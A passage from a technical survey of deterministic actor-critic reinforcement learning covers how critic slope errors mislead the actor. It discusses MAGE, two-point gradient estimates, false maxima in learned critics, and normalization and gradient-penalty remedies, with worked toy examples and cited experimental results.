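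where $L$ is a bound on the size of the actor's Jacobian and the average runs over the states the actor visits, weighted by discounting. The proof takes three lines. By the deterministic policy gradient theorem, the two gradients have the same form and differ only in the action-gradient, so their difference is an average of the Jacobian times the slope error. The size of an average is at most the average of the sizes, and the Jacobian contributes at most $L$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the state weights sum to 1, whereas performance adds up rewards over the whole run. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 100.

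The error in value doesn't appear in the bound. For the rippled critic, where $L = 1$ and the task ends after one action, the bound holds with equality, so the gradient is wrong by $|5\cos(500a)|$. The bumpy critic from the earlier sections shows the same problem at $a = 0.7$. Its value there is too high by 0.135, but its slope is too high by 5.4, which makes the slope +4.0 instead of −1.4.

The bound covers only the actor's present actions, so the bumpy critic passes almost perfectly at $a = 0.5$, despite the false peak further along. It also takes the size of the error in each state before averaging, so it ignores any cancellation between states.

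### The Pendulum test

D'Oro and Jaskowski tested how well ordinary training estimates slopes in Pendulum, a small simulated task in which a motor applies torque to a swinging rod. They gave an actor random weights, never updated it, and trained two critics for it. One critic minimized the ordinary temporal-difference error, the gap between its estimate and its bootstrapped target. The other used their own method, MAGE (model-based action-gradient estimator), which also trains the critic's slopes. Both were trained with the exact dynamics in differentiable form, so errors in a learned model could not affect the comparison. Every 10 steps, the researchers ran 10 trajectories, computed the true action-gradient at each step by differentiating the discounted sum of rewards, and compared it with the critic's.

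Over 4 runs, the action-gradient of MAGE's critic steadily approached the true action-gradient, while the ordinary critic completely failed to predict it. This is direct evidence that a critic's temporal-difference error can fall without a fall in its action-gradient error.

However, the test was unusually hard for the ordinary critic. In D'Oro and Jaskowski's pseudocode, the critic trains only at the actor's own action, $a = \mu(s)$, and here the actor never changed, so the data contained exactly one action per state, with no exploration noise. Adding $c\,(a - \mu(s))$ to such a critic, for any number $c$, changes its slope in the action by $c$ but leaves all its predictions and targets on these data unchanged. Values alone could not have determined the slope, however long training ran. In normal DDPG or TD3 training, the buffer holds noisy actions from many earlier actors, which constrain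 the slope at least loosely. The failure on Pendulum proves that the slope can go untrained, but it is weak evidence of how large the error is in an ordinary run.

### Why ordinary critics still train usable actors

D'Oro and Jaskowski find it surprising that traditional methods learn reasonably good policies even when their gradients are far from the true ones. They connect this to other findings that policy-gradient methods don't behave as the theory behind them predicts, but they don't test an explanation. The noisier data in ordinary training probably explain part of it, and there are several other possible explanations.

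An update based on an inaccurate gradient still improves performance if its direction is within 90 degrees of the true gradient and the step is small enough. For example, if a critic's slopes are all half as steep as they should be, its error is 50 per cent by the Pendulum measure, but its gradient still points in exactly the right direction.

Slope errors can also cancel. An actor's weights affect its actions in many states, and each update averages over a batch. Suppose a shared weight moves the action equally in 256 states, each with a true slope of −1 and a ripple like the one above, but with the crests in unrelated places. The slope error in each state has a typical size of 3.5. Averaging reduces it to about 0.22, so the weight almost certainly moves in the right direction. Errors that favour the same wrong direction across states would not cancel, and a bias shared by the whole network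 might produce such errors.

Finally, accurate values do constrain slopes over longer distances. The average slope between two actions is the difference in value divided by the distance, so if each value is off by at most 0.01, the average slope over a distance of 0.1 is off by at most 0.2. An actor whose steps span many ripples samples slopes at different points on them, and its overall drift may follow the broad hill even though each slope is unreliable. All of these explanations fit the puzzle, and more than one may apply, but choosing between them would require measuring slope error during ordinary training.

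### Compatible critics and gradient networks

The oldest remedy came with the deterministic policy gradient itself. Silver and colleagues asked which critics could replace the true Q-function without changing the policy gradient at all, and gave two conditions that together suffice:

1. At the actor's action, the critic's slope is a linear function of its weights built from the actor's own Jacobian: $\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} = \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)^{\top} w$.
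2. The weights $w$ minimize the mean squared error of that slope, $\mathbb{E}_s \big\|\nabla_a Q_w(s,a) - \nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big\|^2$ at $a=\mu(s)$.

The reason this works is short. At the minimum in condition 2, the derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$ is zero. Because of condition 1, that derivative is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,(\nabla_a Q_w - \nabla_a Q^{\mu})\big),$$

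which is the difference between the critic's policy gradient and the true one. Setting it to zero makes the two equal.

A compatible critic need not have the right slope in any state. For example, if an actor outputs the same number $\theta$ everywhere, its Jacobian is 1. If the true slope is 3 in half the states and −1 in the other half, the correct update is their average, 1. Condition 1 gives the critic the same slope $w$ in every state, and condition 2 sets $w = 1$. The critic's slope is then wrong by 2 in every state, but the errors cancel in the average and the update is exactly right. D'Oro and Jaskowski's bound does not include this cancellation, so it would allow an error of $2/(1-\gamma)$.

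A compatible critic is very restricted. It needs one weight for each weight of the actor, and its slopes depend on the actor's Jacobian, so the fit becomes outdated whenever the actor changes. Condition 2 also requires samples of the true action-gradient, which are hard to obtain. So in practice, Silver and colleagues satisfied condition 1 and fitted $w$ to values by standard methods, which satisfies condition 2 only approximately. The neural critics of DDPG and its successors satisfy neither condition. Work on compatible critics continues on a small scale. *Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025), for example, addresses the slow convergence of first-order updates.

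Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to extend the idea to deep networks. Their algorithm, GProp, has an actor, a critic, and a third network that estimates the action-gradient. The third network learns from exploration noise, without a model of the environment. If the agent perturbs its action by a small vector $\varepsilon$, the value changes by roughly the dot product of the action-gradient and $\varepsilon$, so a network $G(s)$ that learns to predict the change as $G(s)\cdot\varepsilon$ learns the gradient.

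Small perturbations produce small changes in value, which noise in the bootstrapped target can easily hide, while large perturbations make the linear approximation poor. D'Oro and Jaskowski also object that, with neural networks, differentiating a value network to obtain the gradient is simpler and more effective than having a separate network output it. The findings they cite come from outside reinforcement learning, so the comparison with GProp is indirect.

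### Training the critic on its slope errors

MAGE follows directly from the bound. If slope error at the actor's actions is what harms the actor, then training should reduce that error. The true slope is unknown, so MAGE uses the bootstrapped target in place of the true value, as ordinary critic training does, and differentiates it. With $\delta$ for the temporal-difference error, $r(s,a) + \gamma Q_w(s',\mu(s')) - Q_w(s,a)$, the chain rule gives

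$$\nabla_a \delta = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\left(\frac{\partial Q_w}{\partial s'} + \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial Q_w}{\partial a'}\right) - \frac{\partial Q_w}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a' = \mu(s')$ is the next action. The first term is the action's immediate effect on the reward. The second is its effect on later rewards, through the next state. The last is the critic's current action-gradient, which training should match to the sum of the other two. The factor $\partial s'/\partial a$ can't be computed from a recorded transition, which contains the next state but no information on how it would have changed with the action. MAGE therefore learns a differentiable model of the dynamics. One round of training runs as follows.

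1. The agent acts, stores the transition, and fits the dynamics model to the stored data.
2. The algorithm draws a stored state $s$, computes the actor's current action there, and uses the model to predict the next state.
3. It computes $\delta$ and, by backpropagating through the model, $\nabla_a\delta$.
4. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce $\|\nabla_a \delta\| + \lambda|\delta|$.
5. The actor follows the critic's action-gradient as before.

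Training fails without the second term in step 4, even though the bound contains only slopes. When D'Oro and Jaskowski set $\lambda = 0$ on Pendulum, with the exact dynamics, the critic quickly reached a degenerate solution with slopes close to zero everywhere, and no useful learning followed. They don't know the cause. So although accurate values aren't enough to give accurate slopes, fitting the values seems to keep the training of the slopes from collapsing.

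On control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 5 runs each, MAGE built on TD3 learned at least as fast as every baseline in every task over the first 100,000 steps. The most informative baseline is Dyna-TD3, which uses the same learned model and differs only in training the critic on the ordinary temporal-difference error. The results are less clear in long runs on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The best average return was 9,661 for MAGE (spread 2,821) and 8,373 for Dyna-TD3 (spread 1,860), so the difference is smaller than either spread.

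MAGE roughly doubles training time compared with Dyna-TD3, because step 4 requires second derivatives. In the main experiments, it also used the true reward function and its derivatives, which may not be available in a real task. Performance fell only slightly when a network learned the reward from data instead. Using a much smaller dynamics model reduced returns on the one task where D'Oro and Jaskowski tried it.

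### Estimating the slope from two values

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the critic's training alone and change how the actor reads it. Their method, oCPG (off-policy compatible policy gradient), never differentiates the critic. It draws a random vector $u$ from a standard normal distribution, compares the critic's estimates at two actions a short distance apart, and uses

$$\hat{g} = \frac{Q_w(s,\mu(s)+\sigma u) - Q_w(s,\mu(s))}{\sigma}\;u$$

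in place of the action-gradient. If the perturbed action scores higher, the estimate points towards it, and otherwise away from it. Averaged over $u$, the estimate equals the slope of a blurred critic, one that replaces each value with an average over nearby actions. The blurring affects only the actor's update. TD3's target policy smoothing applies noise elsewhere, inside the critic's own targets.

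With $\sigma = 0.1$ a typical perturbation spans about eight waves of the ripple, whose effect on the average disappears almost completely. The averaged estimate is $-2a$, the true slope. Saglam and Kalogerias prove a general version. If $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the critic's values at the perturbed actions, $p$ the number of action dimensions, $B$ a bound on the actor's Jacobian, and $G$ a bound on how fast the true slope changes with the action, then the averaged estimate satisfies

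$$\big\|\hat{\nabla}_\theta J - \nabla_\theta J\big\| \le \frac{B\sqrt{p}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} + G\sigma\right).$$

This bound has the same form as the smoothness inequality above, but it requires only the true function to be smooth, not the critic. A small $\sigma$ magnifies errors in value, while a large $\sigma$ blurs real detail. For the rippled critic at $\sigma = 0.1$, the bracket is about 0.27, whereas differentiating the critic gives a slope error of up to 5.

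The method can't correct a critic whose values are wrong over a wider range of actions. At $a = 0.7$ on the bumpy critic, where the true slope is −1.4, the averaged two-point estimate with $\sigma = 0.1$ is still about +1.0, because blurring weakens the bump but doesn't remove it. Single estimates are also noisy, and the noise grows with the number of action dimensions, $p$. For a critic that is linear in the action, a single estimate is typically $\sqrt{p+2}$ times as large as the critic's slope, or about 4.4 times with 17 dimensions.

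In experiments on six MuJoCo tasks with 10 random seeds, oCPG did significantly better than TD3 and SAC on three tasks and about as well on the others. On Ant, its average return was 5,285, against TD3's 4,225. On Humanoid, the highest-dimensional task, it learned more slowly than TD3. Performance worsened when $\sigma$ fell below 0.1, as expected if the $\epsilon/\sigma$ term dominates.

Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the advantage over TD3 to the gradient estimate because, they say, nothing else differed. But their list of settings shows that the oCPG actor has a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, one sixth of the $3\times10^{-4}$ used for all other networks. The lower rate gives the critic more time to correct its errors, which alone could improve results. They also didn't measure slope errors, and they don't claim that their estimates are more accurate. The experiments are therefore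 stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for this explanation of its advantage.

### Matching distributions of action-gradients

When the environment is random, the same action in the same state can lead to different returns, and the effect of a small change in the action also varies. MAGE fits a single slope to this varying effect. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) train the critic to learn the joint distribution of the return and its action-gradient. Their critic takes random noise as an extra input, so repeated calls produce different possible returns, and differentiating each one gives a possible slope. The algorithm uses random next states from a learned model to build a set of target returns and slopes, then trains the critic to bring its own set closer to the targets.

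Debes and Tuytelaars justify this with a bound like D'Oro and Jaskowski's, but with a Wasserstein distance in place of the slope error. This is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Matching the distributions is therefore enough to make the policy gradient accurate, but it is not necessary. The policy gradient depends only on the average slope, and the distance between two averages is never greater than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. If the method helps, it must be because the distribution is easier to learn reliably than the average alone.

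The analysis also shows that convergence is harder to guarantee when action-gradients are bootstrapped. An ordinary Bellman update shrinks differences between value functions by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge. When the update includes action-gradients, the factor in the theorem becomes $\gamma\kappa$, where $\kappa$ reflects how sensitively the next state and action respond to a change in the current ones. The theorem guarantees convergence only when $\gamma\kappa < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ must stay below about 1.01, which is hard to satisfy in a system where small changes grow. Lowering $\gamma$ relaxes the condition but shortens the planning horizon.

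Debes and Tuytelaars compared methods on six MuJoCo tasks, using data from a learned model throughout. Without added noise, their method only matched the baselines, which included MAGE and TD3 with the ordinary loss. With random scaling of the observations, their method did best on three of the six tasks, while MAGE's performance dropped severely on Walker2d and Humanoid. With noise added to the positions and velocities, their method again did best on three. It takes a lot of computation because it draws and differentiates many samples. The noise-free results limit the case for training on slopes, because the extra information gave the method no clear advantage there over a critic trained on values alone.

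### From slope error to lost return

A bound on the gradient describes only one update, but *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) connects slope error to the return the agent ultimately loses. The paper studies controlled diffusions, systems whose state drifts in a direction that depends on the action while random noise disturbs it. An episode lasts a fixed time $T$, and the agent chooses a new action every $\delta$ units of time, so it makes $H = T/\delta$ decisions.

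Their learner has no trained actor. At each decision $h$ it takes the action $\hat{\pi}_h(x)$ that exactly maximizes the fitted critic $\hat{Q}_h$ in state $x$. If $Q^{\star}_h$ is the value of an action followed by optimal decisions, the return lost relative to the optimal policy satisfies

$$J^{\star} - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{1}{2\delta m}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\nabla_a\big(\hat{Q}_h - Q^{\star}_h\big)\big(x_h,\hat{\pi}_h(x_h)\big)\Big\|^2.$$

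Only the slope errors at the selected actions count, and they enter squared, so halving them cuts the bound to a quarter.

The argument needs an assumption about curvature, the simplest being that $Q^{\star}_h$ is strongly concave in the action, with downward curvature of at least $\delta m$ everywhere. If the fitted critic's maximum is not at a limit on the action, the critic's slope there is zero, so the true slope is equal in size to the slope error. Under the curvature assumption, an action where the true slope is $g$ has a value at most $g^2/(2\delta m)$ below the true maximum. Adding these losses over the decisions gives the bound. The one-state problem has a curvature of 2 and meets the bound exactly. The bumpy critic's maximum is at 0.796, where the slope error is 1.592, and the agent loses $1.592^2/4 = 0.634$ in value.

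The concavity requirement applies to the optimal value function; the fitted critic need not be concave. This is still a strong requirement because it rules out tasks with two separate good actions. For their main learning theorem, Blanchet and colleagues assume concavity only within a few separated regions, each containing one optimal action, and assume that every action outside these regions is clearly worse.

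Blanchet and colleagues then assume that after $k$ episodes the derivatives of the critic's Bellman error, with respect to both states and actions, have shrunk in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt{k}$. The slope errors shrink at the same rate, so the loss is of order $\delta/k$ at each decision and $T/k$ over an episode. The regret, which is the total loss over $K$ episodes, therefore grows only like $\log K$, however short the interval $\delta$ becomes. The constant in front can grow exponentially with $T$, and they give an example showing that no guarantee this general can avoid that growth. As in Debes and Tuytelaars' condition on $\kappa$, the cause is that slope errors pass from one time step to the previous one through the system's dynamics.

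The result doesn't cover DDPG or TD3, whose actors follow the critic's slope but aren't guaranteed to reach its maximum. The rippled critic's highest point is at about $a = 0.003$, so an exact maximizer would lose only about 0.00001. The actor that stopped at 0.505 is also at a point where the critic's slope is zero, but there the slope error is 1.01 and the loss is 0.255.

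## False maxima, narrow peaks and adversarial inputs

A false maximum is a maximum of the learned critic over actions that is not a maximum of the true value function. The rippled critic has one at 0.505, and the bumpy critic has one at 0.796. The ripple is a hundredth of the height of the bump, yet an actor that stops on it loses about 40 per cent as much true value as one that stops on the bump. The height of a false maximum is therefore a poor guide to how much true value an actor loses by stopping there.

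### What counts as a false maximum

The definition needs some tolerance, because taken literally it makes almost every peak of a trained network false. The rippled critic's highest point, for example, is at about 0.003 instead of 0. The term is useful for peaks with no true maximum close by.

An actor can also stop at a genuine local optimum. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such optima by restricting simulated walking tasks so that only actions inside certain spheres have any effect. The value function then has separate peaks with useless actions between them, and a more accurate critic would still have these peaks. Determining whether a peak is genuine or false requires carrying out the actions and measuring the returns, because a plot of the critic alone can't show the difference.

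In a flat region, the critic's value doesn't depend on the action, so the slope is zero and the actor stays where it is. This can happen even when the critic is exactly right. Where the true value jumps, the critic must be wrong, because a neural network's output is continuous and can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp. The ramp isn't a maximum, and it can help by giving the actor a slope to climb. The error becomes harmful if the network overshoots beside the jump and creates a false maximum where the true value is flat.

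### Where false maxima come from

Sparse coverage of actions is one source of false maxima, because the network has to interpolate the critic's values between recorded actions. *SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the offline case, in which the critic can form sharp spurious peaks away from the data and no new experience removes them. Suppose the recorded actions lie on a curved surface within the action space, perhaps because a demonstrator always moved two joints together. The data then determine the critic's values only along that surface. A gradient step on the action usually has a component that points off the surface, so it moves the action away from the surface by a distance proportional to the length of the step.

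Zhao and colleagues avoid this by sampling several actions on the surface and training the actor towards their value-weighted average. If two actions are a distance $\ell$ apart on a surface of curvature at most $\kappa$, the straight line between them strays from the surface by at most $\kappa\ell^2/8$. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\ell = 0.1$, this bound is 0.00125, whereas a gradient step of length 0.1 could stray by almost 0.1. The advantage shrinks quickly as the sampled actions get farther apart.

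Extrapolation can also place the critic's maximum at the edge of the action range. Far enough beyond its data, the output of a network built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) follows a straight line in any given direction. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) fitted such a network to points in a circle of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the network's output kept growing. A critic that extrapolates in this way has its highest value at the edge of the action range, where the slope need not be zero.

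An actor can end up at the edge of its action range even when the data has no gaps. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) removed every reward from a one-dimensional task, so the true value was zero everywhere and any slope in the critic was an error. They trained DDPG's networks on random states and actions. In ten runs, the actor quickly reached one end of its range and gave the same extreme action in every state. Even a slight slope is enough to move the actor to the edge if it keeps the same sign across the range.

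Bootstrapped targets also pass overestimates back to earlier actions, so the critic may have a false maximum at an earlier action even if the data cover that action well.

Discontinuous rewards are hard to fit. The irregular toy critic in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* learned from a reward that is 1 for actions within a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 for all others, so any peak outside that interval is false.

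### Height, width and basin of attraction

A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting actions from which gradient ascent reaches it. The bump in the one-state problem has a width parameter of only 0.05, but its basin runs from about 0.66 to 1, which is 17 per cent of the range. The basin extends almost three widths to the left of the bump because the bump's slope outweighs the true hill's over that distance. It also includes every action between the bump and the right edge, because an actor that starts there gets stuck at the bump, near 0.8, on its way to the best action.

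The table below shows how far the bump's height, width and basin can vary separately. The basins are for very small steps. The last column gives 2 divided by the curvature at the top, which is the step size above which plain gradient ascent can't settle on the peak.

| Bump's height | Bump's width | Critic's estimate at the peak | Basin, share of range | Step-size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 17% | 0.005 |
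| 1 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 12% | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 10.36 | 19% | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 15% | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | no peak | 0% | – |

Making the bump five times narrower shrinks the basin by less than a third, because most of the basin lies to the right, where the true hill leads the actor into the bump. Making the bump ten times higher hardly enlarges the basin. At a height of 0.3, the peak is well below the critic's value of 1 at the best action, so an exact maximizer would not choose it, but an actor that starts in the basin still gets stuck. At a height of 0.1, there is no peak, because the bump's steepest slope is about 1.2 while the hill falls at about 1.5. The actor slows down but continues towards 0.

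An actor has trouble staying on a narrow peak. With a step size of 0.1, it couldn't settle on any peak in the table, because each step near the top would carry it to the other side or out of the bump. Smaller steps, which people often choose for stability, make it easier for the actor to settle on such a peak.

Perrin-Gilbert (2024), in *AFU*, points out that when a critic changes smoothly, its maximum value also changes smoothly, but the action that attains it can jump. If the bump's height grows from 0.63 to 0.64, the critic's maximum rises from 1 to about 1.005, while the maximizing action jumps from 0 to about 0.79. An actor that follows the critic's gradient doesn't make this jump. Here that protects an actor already at 0, but it would also keep an actor from reaching a better action that exploration had just discovered.

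### Missing gradients under sparse rewards

Sparse rewards, which are zero except at a goal, can stop an actor from improving even if the critic has no error to exploit. Matheron and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the agent moves along a line by up to 0.1 per step. The agent starts at 0, and any move to the left of 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

One study ran DDPG with 10,000 random seeds. With a standard form of exploration noise, it succeeded in 94 per cent of runs. When each action had a 10 per cent chance of being random, about 1 per cent of runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In the failed runs, the actor always moved right as fast as it could, although the training batches regularly contained rewarded transitions. Every run that found the reward within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87 per cent of those that hadn't found it after 1,600.

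Once the actor always moves right, an action is worth 1 if it reaches the reward immediately and 0 otherwise, because the actor never turns back. A critic that learns these values is exactly right, but its slope at the actor's action is zero, so the actor doesn't change, and neither do the critic's targets. Matheron and colleagues prove that further updates leave both networks unchanged. Even when they collected data with the optimal policy from step 20,000 onwards, the stuck runs did not recover.

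The estimated and true gains are both zero here, so the actor isn't exploiting the critic. The critic contains the information the actor needs. When Matheron and colleagues used it to score 100 sampled actions and trained the actor towards the best one, the success rate quickly reached 100 per cent. SAC, whose actor samples a range of actions, also solved the task.

Their proof assumes a critic that can represent a jump exactly. With real networks, the actor drifted to the right in about half of all runs but failed in only 1 per cent. They attribute the low failure rate to the ramp that usually replaces the jump and slopes all the way up to the rewarded actions. In a failing run, the critic instead had a slight peak at the actor's action and a valley between it and the reward, both visible only on an enlarged vertical scale. Function approximation can thus help the actor reach the reward,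 or it can replace a missing gradient with a very low false maximum.

### The actor's update and adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker holds the classifier's weights fixed, computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the input $x$, and looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ of limited size:

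$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x + \delta).$$

The actor's update also follows the gradient of a trained network with respect to one of its inputs. Zhao and colleagues say that where the critic has sharp false peaks, climbing its gradient "essentially degenerates into generating adversarial examples for the critic". A critic can therefore be accurate on held-out data but inaccurate at the actor's actions, because held-out data are drawn without regard to the critic's errors, whereas the gradient leads towards actions with unusually high predicted values, whether or not those values are correct.

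The two cases differ, however, in how far the input can move. The attacker keeps $\varepsilon$ small so that the correct label stays the same, which makes any change in the classifier's answer an error. The actor can cross the whole action range, and the true value changes along the way, so some or all of the rise in the critic's estimate may be real.

Actions also have far fewer dimensions than images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a network's output has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each number, shifting every number by 0.01 in the right direction changes the output by about 15. The same shift in an action with 17 dimensions changes the output by only 0.0017. Small changes across many inputs are therefore much less of a danger for a critic, unless its slopes are very steep. The actor is more likely to reach a large error by changing the action a lot.

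An attacker can also tailor a change to each image, while a single actor has to choose actions in every state. As with slope errors, the actor's update averages over a batch, so the other states can outweigh a false peak that appears in only one state, but not one that recurs at similar actions in many states. Exploiting a recurring peak is therefore closer to a universal perturbation, a single change that fools a classifier on many images, though a flexible actor can eventually learn different responses for different states.

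Unlike the classifier under attack, the critic keeps training. If the agent takes the overrated action in the one-state problem, it receives a low reward, and training the critic on that reward lowers the bump. Adversarial training protects classifiers in a similar way, by adding altered inputs with their correct labels to the training set. In longer tasks, however, the critic trains on bootstrapped targets, which may be wrong. In offline training the agent can't try the action, and on a physical robot trying it may cause damage.

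Work on adversarial robustness shows that good average accuracy gives no guarantee at inputs chosen by gradient, and that altered inputs are often misclassified by several separately trained classifiers. Both findings still apply to critics, since two critics can share an error. But a robust classifier should ignore small changes to its input, while a critic often has to respond to them. In the dexterous manipulation tasks that Jain and colleagues used, nearby actions can make the difference between grasping an object and dropping it. An actor could not learn from a critic that was insensitive to the action, even though such a critic would be safe from attack.

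### Layer normalization limits height

Layer normalization rescales the activations in a layer so that, for each input, they have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Ball and colleagues use it in the critic to stop estimates from growing without limit at unfamiliar actions. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the normalized last hidden layer and $w$ the output weights, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^{\top}\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\|.$$

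Standard layer normalization limits the length of $\psi$ to at most the square root of the number of units, so the estimate is bounded for every action, whether or not the action is in the data. Ball and colleagues leave this square-root factor out of their bound. In their circle experiment, layer normalization kept the output bounded outside the data.

One test of layer normalization used an agent based on SAC that draws half of each training batch from earlier recorded data. On three tasks with a simulated robotic hand and sparse rewards, removing layer normalization lowered average performance and made results vary more between runs. A second test kept only the 22 expert human demonstrations out of the 500 recorded trajectories. The agent still did better than earlier methods with layer normalization, but made no progress on any of the three tasks without it.

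This is strong evidence that layer normalization prevents runaway estimates when data are scarce, and *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) gives the same reason for using it. The evidence is weaker for false maxima in general, because the bound limits the critic's values but not its slope. The bumpy critic never exceeds 1.4, so a bound of 1.4 would leave the whole bump in place.

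Batch normalization is less suited to this purpose because it rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) points out that these statistics come from stored actions during the critic's training. They can therefore make the critic inaccurate at the current actor's actions. Layer normalization avoids this mismatch because it computes its statistics from each input separately.

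### Spectral normalization limits slope

A limit on slope restricts how high a false peak can rise between recorded actions. Suppose the critic is exactly right at a recorded action $a_0$, and neither the critic nor the true value has a slope above $L$. Then the error at any other action satisfies

$$|e(a)| \le 2L\,|a - a_0|.$$

In the one-state problem, the true slope is at most 2. With $L = 2$ and a recorded action every 0.1, no action is more than 0.05 from a recorded one, so the error can't exceed 0.2 and a bump of height 1 is impossible. The same limit is of little use where the nearest recorded action is far away.

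Spectral normalization limits slope by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Four layers that each stretch by up to 3 can together produce a slope of 81, and normalization lowers that limit to 1. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) borrowed the technique from generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns from the gradient of a second network, much as an actor learns from the gradient of a critic.

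One study examined why large networks work badly in actor-critic methods. On one task where the large network failed, its critic had a higher loss on the replay buffer than the small network's critic, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The gradients also grew during training, and the actor's gradients had large spikes. The large network already used layer normalization, so bounding the critic's estimates had not been enough to control the gradients.

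The table shows scores for a DDPG agent that learns from camera images, averaged over ten random seeds after 500,000 frames. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Task | Small network | Large network | Large network with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
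| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

The effect is too large to be chance, but its cause is less certain. Bjorck and colleagues normalized layers in both the actor and the critic, so the critic's smoothness may not explain the whole effect. They also did not normalize the first and last layers, so the product of the layers' stretching factors has no fixed limit. The experiments did not measure false maxima either, and a steep slope can destabilize training without any peak to trap the actor.

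*Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the effect of smoothness from that of optimization in experiments on DQN, which has no actor. Moving the spectral norm out of the network and into the Adam optimizer's update step was enough to recover the performance of spectral normalization. Part of the benefit of spectral normalization in actor-critic methods may likewise come from better-scaled updates rather than a smoother critic.

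*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports that normalizing every layer of a DQN critic, which caps its slope at 1, can substantially lower performance. A cap this tight can prevent the critic from fitting the true value, as it would in the one-state problem, where the true value has slopes of up to 2. In the DQN experiments, normalizing only the layer with the most parameters worked best.

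### Gradient and value penalties

A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes without forbidding them. In the general form given by *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024), training minimizes the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$, where $f$ is the network, $x$ its input and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Knowing how steep the true value function is would help in choosing $\lambda$. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (2022) derives a limit on the Q-function's action-gradient from the steepness of the reward, but this gives no limit when the reward jumps, because its steepness is then unbounded.

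*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the penalty enforces smoothness only over the inputs from which its samples are drawn. If those are all recorded actions, a sharp peak can remain in a gap between them. The penalty also slows the critic's learning. *HG2P* (2024), a method for navigating mazes, therefore raises the number of critic updates to five for each actor update.

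Flattening the critic can make the actor's behaviour more erratic, as Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, show. At a peak inside the action range the action-gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero as the state changes and the peak moves. Differentiating this condition gives the rate at which the best action $a^*$ moves:

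$$\nabla_s a^*(s) = -\big(\nabla^2_{aa} Q_w\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{sa} Q_w.$$

If the action-gradient changes with the state at a rate of at most $M$, and the peak's downward curvature is at least $\mu$, the best action moves with the state at a rate of at most $M/\mu$. With $M = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the limit is 0.5. A penalty that halves $M$ but reduces $\mu$ to 0.2 raises the limit to 2.5.

Lee and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the action-gradient between nearby and successive states, and add a term that preserves curvature. The curvature condition held in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states in ordinary critics, compared with 64 to 100 per cent with the added term. The figures for ordinary critics suggest that trained critics usually lack a neat peak like those in the one-state problem. Where the condition fails, the critic may be nearly flat in some direction or have its maximum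 at the edge of the action range. *POISE* (2026) also regularizes the critic's action-gradients, whereas most earlier work on smooth control constrained the actor.

Penalizing a critic's higher derivatives does not directly push it towards flatness, because a straight slope has zero second derivative however steep it is. *Neural Actor--Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026) penalizes high-order action derivatives to control the error in the action-gradient. This addresses the gap that ordinary training leaves in the smoothness inequality of the previous section.

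*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) instead penalizes the critic's value at the actor's own action, relative to its value at the recorded action. The penalty therefore applies where the actor uses the critic's gradient, and it follows the actor into gaps that a penalty at recorded actions would miss. But it applies whether or not the higher estimate is wrong, so it can also lower the critic's estimate for an action that is better than the recorded one.

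## The feedback loop between actor and critic

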